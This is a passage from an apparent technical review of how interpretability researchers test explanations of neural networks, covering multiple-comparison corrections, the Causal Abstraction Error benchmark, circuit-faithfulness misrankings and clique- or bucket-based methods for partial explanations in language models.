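The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each interval gets an error probability of 0.05% instead of 5%, and the chance that any of the 100 intervals misses its candidate's true score is still at most 5%. For a fixed Hoeffding range of ±0.05, the correction raises the number of tests per candidate only from 738 to 1,659, because the number of candidates enters the formula through a logarithm. Researchers can run fewer tests by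 dropping clearly bad candidates early, which confidence sequences allow. They can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report, instead of the chance of making even one error. Asiaee asks anyone who skips the correction to state that the intervals are optimistic.

The Bonferroni correction doesn't work for alignments found by gradient descent, such as the learned rotations of Geiger, Wu and colleagues. There are infinitely many possible rotations, so there is no finite number of candidates to divide by. The researcher can instead fix the rotation once training ends and then estimate its score on inputs not used in the search. Because this tests only one candidate, 738 tests are again enough.

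## Testing whether a measure can tell right explanations from wrong ones

As the claim about U and V showed, a measure can give a perfect score to a misleading explanation, and running more tests doesn't help. Researchers can check a measure on cases where they already know the right explanation. The measured error should be low for that explanation and high for a deliberately broken version of it.

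*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. One measure, recall, is the share of the images activating the neuron that show the proposed concept. Recall is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal", which is too broad. Another measure, precision, is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the neuron. It is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow. So neither measure is enough by itself to identify the right concept.

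### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures this way. They collected ten systems with widely accepted high-level explanations and wrote the translation between the levels by hand. They then broke each case by changing the explanation, the translation or the system.

| Detailed system | Explanation | One way they broke it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 gas particles | ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | raise the density |
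| Individual predators and prey | Lotka-Volterra population equations | make prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| 1,000 diffusing particles | heat equation in one dimension | set the diffusion rate to zero |
| Vibrations in a 16 × 16 lattice | heat equation in two dimensions | make diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnetic atoms | Ising model, a grid of interacting spins | double the strength of the interaction |
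| Transformer compiled with Tracr | program that ranks tokens | reverse the ranking |
| Genes in six cells of a fly embryo | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | apply the rule to cells that aren't neighbours |
| Wires of a 2-bit adder | arithmetic on whole numbers | replace XOR with OR |
| Voltages in a smaller adder | Boolean gates | replace XOR with OR |
| Transistors of the MOS 6502 processor | gates or machine instructions | hold one bit of a register at 0 |

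The measures fall into four families:

- Observational measures, such as mean squared error and KL divergence, compare outputs on ordinary inputs.
- Functional measures compare how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the inputs.
- Information-theoretic and representational measures look at what information the internal states carry, for example whether a simple classifier can read a high-level variable from them.
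- Causal measures, including IIA, compare the two models under interventions.

Méloux and colleagues converted each score to an error between 0 and 1. To pass, a measure had to give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and broken ones an error of at least 0.15. They also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen broken explanation gets a higher error than a randomly chosen valid one. The AUROC doesn't depend on the two thresholds. It is 0.5 for a measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

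Many measures dropped out because they apply to only a few systems. Five, for instance, compare whole trajectories and need a system that changes over time. Scores based on the information bottleneck, which weighs compression against relevance, gave high errors even to valid explanations, and so did several functional measures. Some measures rarely gave high errors to valid explanations but missed many broken ones. The measures based on causal abstraction had the highest AUROC and worked on the most systems.

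The comparison was fairer to some measures than to others. Méloux and colleagues say that the Sobol indices, a group of functional measures, were often computed from too few samples, so their poor results don't show that they are uninformative. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the scores, and the conversion to a 0–1 scale makes the thresholds harder for some measures to meet. For example, they convert R², the share of variation an explanation accounts for, to (1 − R²)/2, so a broken explanation counts as detected only if R² is 0.70 or lower.

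### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), did best. For a single test, the error e is the distance between the two routes, as before. This distance can cover any chosen set of high-level variables, including intermediate ones. The definition allows several ways of combining e across tests, but in the experiments the CAE is always the mean over many tests.

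The top-down version generates each test as follows:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, from one up to a limit.
2. Choose which ones, with every combination of that size equally likely.
3. Choose a value for each, with all of its values equally likely.
4. For each value, choose a network state that translates into it, and put the network in that state.
5. In some of the tests, also disturb the unmapped variables.
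6. Run both models and record e.

The bottom-up version sets network variables at random, then translates those settings upward. The two versions resemble the ISIL and IC measures of Zennaro and colleagues, respectively, but use a mean instead of a maximum and can handle continuous variables.

Both versions give an error of 0 to the same explanations, but they can give different errors to others. For example, suppose we set only Q, the poor high-level variable from earlier, which is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. The top-down version sets Q to 1 in half the tests. Three network settings implement Q = 1, and two of them give the wrong output when c = 0, so the error is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The bottom-up version chooses equally among all four settings of N1 and N2, two of which give the wrong output when c = 0, so the error is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

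Step 5 tests the claim that the parts left out of an explanation are irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* used a similar idea earlier. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a list of activations that can be resampled without changing the network's behaviour, then resamples them and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Méloux and colleagues instead use random noise. They draw a new value for a Boolean variable, shift an integer by −1, 0 or 1, and use Gaussian noise for a continuous variable. The algorithm has no variables matching the parts left out, so the noise doesn't affect it, and any effect on the network's output adds to the error.

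The original toy claim leaves N2 unmapped. Suppose we set N2 to 0 or 1 at random and change nothing else. The new value differs from the old one half the time, and the difference affects the output only if a = 1 and c = 0. The output therefore changes with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which shows that the alignment is wrong.

This works even alongside interventions that can't expose the claim by themselves. Forcing C and N3 to the same value never produced a disagreement, but if we also resample N2 each time, the error rises from 0 to 1/8. Under the better alignment, N1 and N2 both belong to P, so there is no unmapped variable to disturb. (An error of 0.125 is too high for a valid explanation under the thresholds above, and too low for a broken one.)

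### Six explanations broken on purpose

Méloux and colleagues also built six small experiments, each with a valid explanation and a broken one. The broken explanations still predict the right output on ordinary inputs, so a measure based only on those outputs can't detect the fault. The last three columns of the table show which causal measures detected it.

| Experiment | What the system does | What the broken explanation says | IIA | CAE without step 5 | CAE |
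| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hidden confounder | final prey count is multiplied by 1 + γr, with r normally 0 | r has no effect | no | no | yes |
| 2. Backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b), with a and b normally 0 | a and b have no effect | no | no | yes |
| 3. Wrong intermediate | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = (2/3)m + 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4. False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
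| 5. Unreachable states | m is only ever 0 or 2; y = 1 if m > 1.5 | y = 1 if m ≥ 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | no | yes | yes |

In experiments 1 and 2, the fault involves only unmapped variables, so a measure that never disturbs them can't detect it. In experiment 1, the error was close to 0 without step 5 and close to 1 with it. In experiment 2, resampling a and b makes a XOR b equal to 1 half the time, which gives the wrong output whenever m is 0. If x is 0 as often as it is 1, the explanation therefore fails on a quarter of the tests.

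IIA easily detects that the explanation in Experiment 4 is wrong. Suppose x is 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Copying m from the source sets it to 3, and the explanation then predicts y = 5. But in the system, y doesn't depend on m, so it stays at 2.

IIA can't detect the fault in experiment 3, because it takes m from each model's own source run. If x is 1 in the source, m is 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation, and both models give z = 5. The CAE instead sets m to the same number in both models. With m = 6, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

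But it's debatable whether this counts as a failure of IIA. If we multiply the system's m by 1.5 to get the explanation's m, the two models agree under every intervention, so the broken explanation is wrong only about the scale of m. One advantage of interchange interventions is that the experimenter doesn't need to know that scale.

The IIA results for experiments 5 and 6 are the opposite of what we would expect from its definition. In experiment 5, the two rules disagree only when m is 1, but m is never 1 in an ordinary source run, so IIA should miss the fault. In experiment 6, if we copy m from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = 0, the system gives y = 5 and the explanation gives 2, so IIA should detect the fault. The implementation may explain both results. If it swaps only variables that affect the output in the proposed explanation, it would never swap m in experiment 6. If its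 source runs include forced values of m, m could be 1 in experiment 5.

Méloux and colleagues calculated each measure 100 times each for the valid explanation and the broken one. They counted the broken explanation as "detected" if a Mann-Whitney test showed that one set of scores tended to be higher. With that many runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Someone evaluating a single explanation has no valid version to compare it with, so they need to know what a score means by itself.

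### Thirty interventions and what they can show

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for the CAE to separate valid explanations from broken ones nearly every time. Méloux and colleagues report several exceptions:

- The gas simulation needed more, because its results vary more from run to run.
- In the backup-path experiment, the versions without step 5 failed however many interventions they used.
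- When the researchers added noise to the gene network, the top-down version needed 25 to 30 interventions and the bottom-up version needed more. Bottom-up sampling often puts the network near the threshold between two high-level values, where a little noise can change the translation.
- In the experiment with unreachable states, step 5 made detection slower. The disturbance sometimes pushed the system into the same region as the unreachable states, which raised the error of the valid explanation too.

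Whether 30 tests are enough to expose a broken explanation depends on how often it fails. If it fails on about 10% of tests, 30 independent tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, but if it fails on 1%, the chance is only 26%. Thirty tests also give a poor estimate of the error, because the Hoeffding range from the previous section would be about ±0.25, five times the gap between the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15.

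For partial explanations, the error should also grow as the explanation gets worse. Méloux and colleagues checked this with the gas. At low density, both gas laws had errors between 0.01 and 0.06. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law climbed steadily. The van der Waals equation allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, and its error stayed below 0.05 for longer. At high densities, both errors were close to 1.

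They also changed the ideal gas law so that pressure was proportional to temperature raised to the power α. The error was near 0 at the correct value, α = 1, and rose on both sides, to about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and 0.42 at α = 1.5. So the error ranked the formulas correctly on each side of α = 1, but it differed between exponents equally far from 1.

The score was less useful for choosing between two good explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that the van der Waals equation was slightly more accurate in most conditions at low density, but their figures favour the ideal gas law in two of the three:

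| Quantity predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Each number comes from only ten samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Which variables to disturb, and how

Step 5 can penalize a correct explanation if the step disturbs the wrong variables. For example, the explanation of the hand-wired network for the two-pairs task legitimately leaves out the second hidden layer, but filling that layer with noise would ruin the network's output.

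Méloux and colleagues avoid this by letting the modeller label some variables as internal, which exempts them from the test. In the 2-bit adder, for example, they exempt the wires inside the gates. The result depends on the labels. If the person proposing the toy claim labelled N2 as internal, step 5 would never test it. A safer rule would exempt a variable only if the mapped variables inside the network determine its value. That rule would allow exempting the second hidden layer but not N2.

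The error also depends on the replacement values. In the modified toy network, V is 0 on every input, but the output would turn on if V were 1. Suppose we map N1 and N2 to P and N3 to C, and leave U and V unmapped. This explanation is right on all ordinary inputs. If we set V to 0 or 1 at random, however, the output is wrong whenever V becomes 1 and the correct answer is 0. This happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of tests, an error of about 0.19, which is high enough for the explanation to count as broken. If we instead take V from a run on another input, it stays at 0 and the error is 0.

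The explanations in experiments 1 and 2 are wrong in the same way, since they ignore pathways that do nothing in ordinary runs. Again, whether to call these explanations invalid depends on what they are for.

Tests on language models suggest that the choice of replacement signals can change which explanation looks best. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated circuits by keeping the circuit's connections and replacing the signals on all the others. They started with four circuits from published studies and ten from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They then made alternatives of the same size by swapping some parts of each circuit for an equal number from outside it.

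They then compared pairs of these alternatives. The usual faithfulness score is based on the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. They called a pair misranked if this score preferred the circuit that did worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. For the four published circuits, the shares of misranked pairs were:

| Task | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
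| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a year with a later one | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Some of the mistakes were large. With zeros on the year task, the higher-ranked circuit in misranked pairs gave the right kind of answer 25.5 percentage points less often than the lower-ranked one. Among circuits found by four automated search methods, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked even with values from other prompts.

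Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced signals, which make the rest of the circuit work under unusual conditions. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of misranking, the ranking became correct in 96.

Their results don't establish that values from other prompts are the best replacement, because they measured behaviour on new prompts using that same kind of replacement, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some reversals also occur because KL divergence and agreement between answers measure different things. Like the circuit tests on GPT-2 small described earlier, these experiments don't compare the network with a high-level algorithm.

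### Known answers from other sources

Most of the evidence for the CAE comes from Méloux and colleagues, who proposed it. They chose the systems, the valid explanations and the ways of breaking them, and two of their six small experiments test for the kind of fault that step 5 is meant to find. They acknowledge that others could dispute these choices, and suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly running blind evaluations.

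The ten larger systems provide little evidence about step 5, because at least eight of them have no unmapped variables to disturb. (One appendix lists the 2-bit adder and the gene network as exceptions, but another says the adder has none either.) In the compiled transformer, the only neural network, the measures can use only the input tokens and output ranks, so the benchmark doesn't test an explanation of the network's internal steps. All the high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the measure works for explanations that involve chance.

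InterpBench could provide a harder test for neural networks. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), its transformers have the same circuits as networks compiled with Tracr, but their weights and activations are closer to those of naturally trained networks. The paper describes what 163 components do in 84 of these circuits and uses the descriptions to grade explanations written by language models. Someone could also introduce errors into the descriptions and check whether a measure gives the incorrect versions worse scores.

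Another useful control is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several kinds of analysis, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. If a measure gives similar scores to explanations of a trained network and a random one, a high score isn't evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm.

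A measure can pass all these tests and still give a good score to a contrived alignment. Méloux and colleagues say the CAE doesn't prevent this, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that a common method for learning alignments treats a low training loss as sufficient evidence.

Errors in a measure also make comparisons between methods less reliable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) ranks methods for finding circuits and causal variables in language models, and reports that learned rotations do best at finding variables.

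Researchers can also compare several candidate explanations by looking for interventions on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They start with every candidate that fits the observations, run an intervention for which some candidates predict different results, and discard those that predict the wrong one. They repeat this until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. If the correct explanation was on the original list, the remaining candidates must all predict the system's response to every allowed intervention correctly.

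This can take far fewer tests than random sampling. Forcing N1 to 0 or 1 on a random input disproves the toy claim only one time in eight, but forcing it to 1 on an input with b = c = 0 disproves it in a single test. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit, so ordinary images couldn't show whether a network used shape or colour. The method determined which it used with an average of 13.6 edits per image, and the conclusions were correct whenever the true explanation was on the list.

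The method can fail without warning when the network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on. All the candidates are then wrong, but the surviving candidates may still agree on every allowed intervention. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

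## Finding the inputs on which a partial explanation holds

Two very different networks can both have an IIA of about 80%. Suppose we test every pair from a set of 1,000 inputs. In the first network, all swaps among 894 of the inputs agree with the algorithm, and every swap that involves one of the other 106 fails. The score is 0.894², or about 80%. In the second network, a random 20% of the pairs fail, so the score is again 80%. Someone who can recognize the 894 inputs has an exact explanation of the first network on those inputs. In the second network, the largest set of inputs without a failing pair almost certainly has fewer than 40 members.

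We could tell these two networks apart by computing a separate score for each input, but such scores don't always show which swaps fail. In the toy claim, every input with c = 0 fails on two of its eight swaps as a base, and every input with a = 1 fails on two of its eight swaps as a source. Neither count depends on b, yet a swap fails only if b differs between the base and the source, which we can see only by looking at pairs of inputs.

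### A graph of swappable inputs

We can draw a graph with one node for each input and join two inputs with an edge if the network and the algorithm agree on the swap in both directions. A clique is a set of inputs in which every two share an edge, so the network and the algorithm agree on every swap within it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used such a graph to study partial agreement in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*.

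The 8 inputs of the toy claim form 28 pairs. All 12 pairs with the same b are joined by an edge, and so are 9 of the 16 pairs with different b, giving 21 edges. The other 7 pairs account for all 8 failed swaps, because one pair, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), fails in both directions.

The largest clique has five of the eight inputs: the four with b = 1, plus (0, 0, 1). On these five, a and a AND b are always equal, so N1 really does hold the value of P. But a second clique is just as large, and there are two more that we can't extend by adding another input:

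| Clique | Inputs | Values of P | Swaps that should change the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 1, plus (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 and 1 | 5 of 25 |
| b = 0, plus (0, 1, 1) | 5 | only 0 | 0 of 25 |
| a = 0 | 4 | only 0 | 0 of 16 |
| c = 1 | 4 | 0 and 1 | 0 of 16 |

The last three cliques provide no evidence for the claim. No swap within them should change the output, so their do-nothing baseline is 100%.

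Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore counted a clique only if it contained both values of the variable. That was enough for their task, where the variable always affects the answer, but it would accept the clique with c = 1. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues instead required at least one pair for which the swap should change the output. Only the top row of the table passes this test. The test is still weak, because even a clique of several hundred inputs needs only one such pair.

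In the 2020 experiment, BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but the reverse doesn't hold. Without "not", the implication goes the other way. The proposed algorithm determines which of the two words is more general, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". The researchers ran about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT, one for each ordered pair of 2,678 examples, and found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest clique, less than 4% of the dataset, contained only 13 of the 69 words that the dataset uses as the more specific of the two, so it seems to reflect related meanings.

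The 2021 experiment used a harder task, with sentences like "every silly professor sells not every book". The best candidate variable was the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "book" and "chair". Among 1,000 examples, the largest clique had 383 examples for BERT and 7 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that did much worse on the task. The researchers also tried 22 variants of the algorithm in which this variable depended on more or fewer words, but none produced a larger clique.

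The size of a clique isn't comparable with an IIA. The 383 examples are 38% of the inputs, but the swaps among them are only 15% of all swaps. A network with a clique of this size could therefore have an overall IIA anywhere from about 15% to nearly 100%.

### Giving different inputs different algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues consider cliques too strict, because a single failed swap is enough to exclude an input. They also say that the network may follow a different algorithm on the excluded inputs.

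They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it was right on all 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable P:

- P holds a single number, X, Y or Z, and the output adds the other two.
- P holds the sum of two numbers, X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z, and the output adds the third.
- P holds the whole sum, and the output copies it.

For each candidate, they used gradient descent to look for P in a 256-dimensional part of each of the network's 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could find only the whole sum. In between, the accuracy of the other candidates changed gradually, and the most accurate were X + Y and Z. The researchers suggest that X + Y did better than the other two partial sums because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes Y it can use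 X but not yet Z.

The whole sum had perfect accuracy in every layer, but this result is not very informative. If P is the whole sum, swapping P means replacing the base's answer with the source's answer, so any part of the network that carries all the information about the input will pass the test. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer.

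The method combines several algorithms into one causal model by dividing the inputs among them. For example, the model might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and use the trivial model if X is 7 or more. For each input, only the chosen algorithm's variables are active, and the others have an empty value.

This gives two numbers to report, faithfulness (the IIA) and strength (the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. If every input is assigned to "add X and Y first" instead, strength is 1, but faithfulness may be poor.

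To choose the assignment, they build a graph for each algorithm. An edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap agrees in both directions, 0.5 if it agrees in one, and 0 if it agrees in neither. The average edge weight is the IIA without the trivial swaps of an input with itself. For the toy claim, it is (21 + 6 × 0.5) / 28 = 85.7%, compared with 87.5% with those swaps included.

The procedure then has three steps:

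1. For each algorithm, sort the unassigned inputs by the number of edges they have. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold.
2. Give the largest of these groups to its algorithm, and remove its inputs from all the graphs.
3. Repeat until no algorithm can take any more inputs, then assign the rest to the trivial model.

This search is fast but doesn't always find the largest group. On the toy graph with a threshold of 100%, the best-connected inputs are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which belong to all four cliques in the table above. The next four inputs are tied, and depending on which we choose, the search can end with any of the four cliques, including the three that provide no evidence.

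Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 7 of the addition network, with IIA thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At thresholds of 90% and above, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms did. For example, combining Z with Y + Z covered more than either alone. Combining all the candidates covered the most. At 80%, the single algorithms covered as many inputs as the combinations.

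Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), with 64 possible inputs. The researchers studied layer 10. The task can be solved by working from the inside out, or by first moving the outer NOT inwards, which turns this example into X OR NOT Y. When the required IIA was 100%, single algorithms covered at most 50% of the inputs, while one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another combination covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every model covered all the inputs.

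The 50% and 75% should be compared with a baseline, because swaps with no effect would give the same numbers. Each of these variables has two values, and each value occurs in 32 of the 64 inputs. If a swap does nothing, all 32 inputs that share a value still agree with each other, so one algorithm covers 50%. A second algorithm can then cover 16 of the remaining 32 in the same way, for a total of 75%. The 88% exceeds this baseline, so it is better evidence. The addition task has a much lower baseline. Only 100 of its 1,000 inputs share a given value of X, so swaps with no effect would give a single algorithm a strength of 10%.

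Strength also doesn't measure whether a combined model holds for swaps between groups, because the procedure tests only swaps between inputs in the same group. Nor does it measure whether a group has a recognizable pattern, since each group is just a list of inputs. "Adds X and Y first when X is at most 3" is a useful explanation, but a list of several hundred number triples with no visible pattern explains little, even if its strength and faithfulness are the same.

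### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li and colleagues look for a pattern in the groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one high-level variable, using any standard method.
3. Build the graph, and search it for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs share an edge. This group is a bucket. Remove it, search again if more buckets are wanted, and put the remaining inputs in a last bucket.
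4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the highest density (the share of pairs with an edge) and stops when the density would fall below 0.98. This threshold tolerates a little noise, but it doesn't guarantee that every input in the bucket fits. A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and 99 of those can lack an edge, so one input could have no edge to any of the others and still be included.

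An IIA of about 98% within a bucket also follows from the threshold, because the search keeps only groups that score at least that high. The informative results are the bucket's size, whether its swaps should change the output, and how well the explanation does on new inputs.

The first experiment used the GPT-2 small model trained on (a AND b) OR c, where each letter stands for a comparison between two of six input tokens. Li and colleagues deliberately started with an incomplete algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. They found a location partway through the network where swapping this variable gave an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split into two buckets, one where a AND b was false and one where it was true. The IIA was high within each bucket and low between them.

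This can happen in the toy network. Suppose we claim that N3 holds the final answer, when it actually holds c. If a AND b is 0 in both inputs, the answer is just c, and all 36 swaps agree. If a AND b is 1 in both, the answer is always 1, and all 4 swaps agree. But only 12 of the 24 swaps between the two groups agree. The total is 52 of 64, or 81%, which is close to the measured 78%, so the location probably holds c. The second bucket's high score means little by itself, since every input in it has the same answer.

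This split suggested adding a AND b to the algorithm as a separate variable. Li and colleagues found a location for it with a nearly perfect score, and an earlier location with an intermediate score. Sorting the inputs by their swaps at the earlier location gave a bucket in which a was always false, which suggested that a was a further variable. They conclude that the network computes (a AND b) OR c rather than the equivalent (a OR c) AND (b OR c). The location for a AND b is good evidence for this, though a search for a OR c and b OR c would compare the two more directly. The method also relied on people who already knew which variables might explain the buckets.

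**Entity binding.** The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the name by the position of the matching sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that this hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, and Li and colleagues tested whether their method would find the same failure without being given its location.

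They ran swaps between 512 correctly answered prompts, and only 24% of the pairs shared an edge. The search produced a bucket that held mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while the other bucket held mostly questions about the fourth to ninth. A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected a region with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Its region had an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%.

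This bucket is the most convincing in the three experiments because most of its swaps should change the answer. If the four positions are equally common, a swap that does nothing would agree with the algorithm only a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues take the second classifier's better score as a sign that the model's own features encode the boundary, but a classifier can also raise its score by selecting fewer and easier prompts, so we also need to compare the sizes of the regions the two classifiers select.

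Gur-Arieh and colleagues had dealt with the same failure by improving the algorithm instead of restricting the inputs. They let the position signal spread over neighbouring sentences and added the two other mechanisms described earlier. This raised the average score from 0.44 for exact position alone to 0.95, where 1 means the same probabilities as Gemma's. Giving every name the same probability scored 0.50, so exact position alone was worse than having no hypothesis. A bucket can show where an explanation fails, but improving the explanation still requires an idea about what happens on those inputs.

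**Factual recall.** The third experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the language of a city separately from its country, continent and other attributes. It used prompts such as "People in Paris speak", with base and source prompts that differed only in the city. The researchers trained an alignment that was meant to change the language and leave the other attributes alone. On new examples, its IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs in the graph shared an edge.

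The search found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large language groups but doesn't capture language in general.

I think even this overstates how good the alignment is. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city with that of another should change nothing, so a swap that had no effect would pass almost every test in the English bucket. It would also produce a Spanish bucket in the same way, and would fail on nearly all pairs of cities with different languages. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 15% Spanish-speaking, pairs within these two groups would make up 11% of all pairs, close to the measured density. A clique for a binary variable is required to contain both values. The equivalent rule here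 would require at least two languages, and both buckets would fail it.

### One score for several mechanisms

A high overall score can also combine several mechanisms, so high scores need breaking down as well as low ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this with circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They scored circuits by the share of the logit gap recovered, as in the GPT-2 small experiment described earlier, but their scores could fall below 0 or rise above 1.

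In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The researchers then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so its scores would not show that the two tasks used different mechanisms. It shared 28% of its connections with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit.

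The same problem can occur within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks, then tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task worked on another. Each circuit worked on the other's version in 43 of 136 comparisons, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the inputs before searching for circuits, using estimates of how much each connection contributes to each answer.

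However, different circuits don't always mean different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed, varied how common the input words were, and found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. A split in the inputs may therefore show that a network stores the same value in different places, in which case the explanation needs a better alignment rather than a new algorithm.

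### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

One objection to all these methods is that discarding the failures is enough to get a high score. The network from the start of this section whose failures are scattered at random has an IIA of 80%, but a thorough search would find a set of about 38 inputs with an IIA of 100%, or about 50 inputs if the search needs a density of only 0.98. These sets arise by chance, so on new inputs the score would go back to 80%.

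One answer is to calculate how large a group could arise by chance. Geiger, Richardson and Potts did this for a graph with 2,678 nodes in which each pair has a 50% chance of sharing an edge. The expected number of cliques of any given size above 20 was less than 10⁻⁸, so chance can't explain their clique of 98. The 50% is higher than it needs to be, since random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree in both directions only 25% of the time. But the calculation covers only random failures. If swaps had no effect, all 1,339 examples with the same relation between their two words would form a clique, which would be overwhelming evidence by this calculation. So to count as evidence, a group must be large and must also include swaps that should change the output.

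It is better to train a classifier to predict which inputs belong to the group before running swaps on them. We can then give it inputs not used in the search, run swaps among those it accepts, and report their IIA. The classifier uses only information available before those swaps, so it can't reject an input for failing. In the toy example, the rule "b = 1" would work as this classifier. It leaves out (0, 0, 1), which also belongs to the clique, but all 16 swaps among the inputs it accepts agree.

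Li and colleagues split their data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A high IIA on the test inputs shows that the boundary also holds for inputs outside the graph, but not that the explanation is right on the selected inputs. For example, a classifier could learn to recognize English-speaking cities perfectly even if swaps among those cities don't test the explanation.

The classifier's accuracy and the IIA of the region it selects also measure different things. In the factual recall experiment, the classifier put 90% of new cities in the right bucket, which shows that Llama's activations contain information about a city's language group. We would expect that whether or not the alignment works. The highest-weighted features were only loosely related to the languages.

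Testing on new inputs also doesn't help if they all come from the same template. The rule for entity binding covers lists of ten short sentences. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items, the position signal nearly vanished throughout the first half of the list, except at the first item. A classifier that accepts questions about the second and third items could be wrong about both on such inputs. Anyone who wants to use a bucket on longer documents has to test it on them first.

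Researchers who try many classifiers and report the one with the best test score need another set of inputs for the final score, as they do with alignments. The problem is smaller for Pîslar and colleagues, who ran swaps on every possible input and so have no new inputs to generalize to. Their strength figures are exact for those inputs, but a search over so many possible groups can still find large groups by chance.

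### What the wrong answers would show

Li and colleagues discard inputs that the network answers incorrectly, so that they don't count the network's own mistakes against an explanation. The algorithm always gives the right answer, so it disagrees with the network on these inputs even without a swap.

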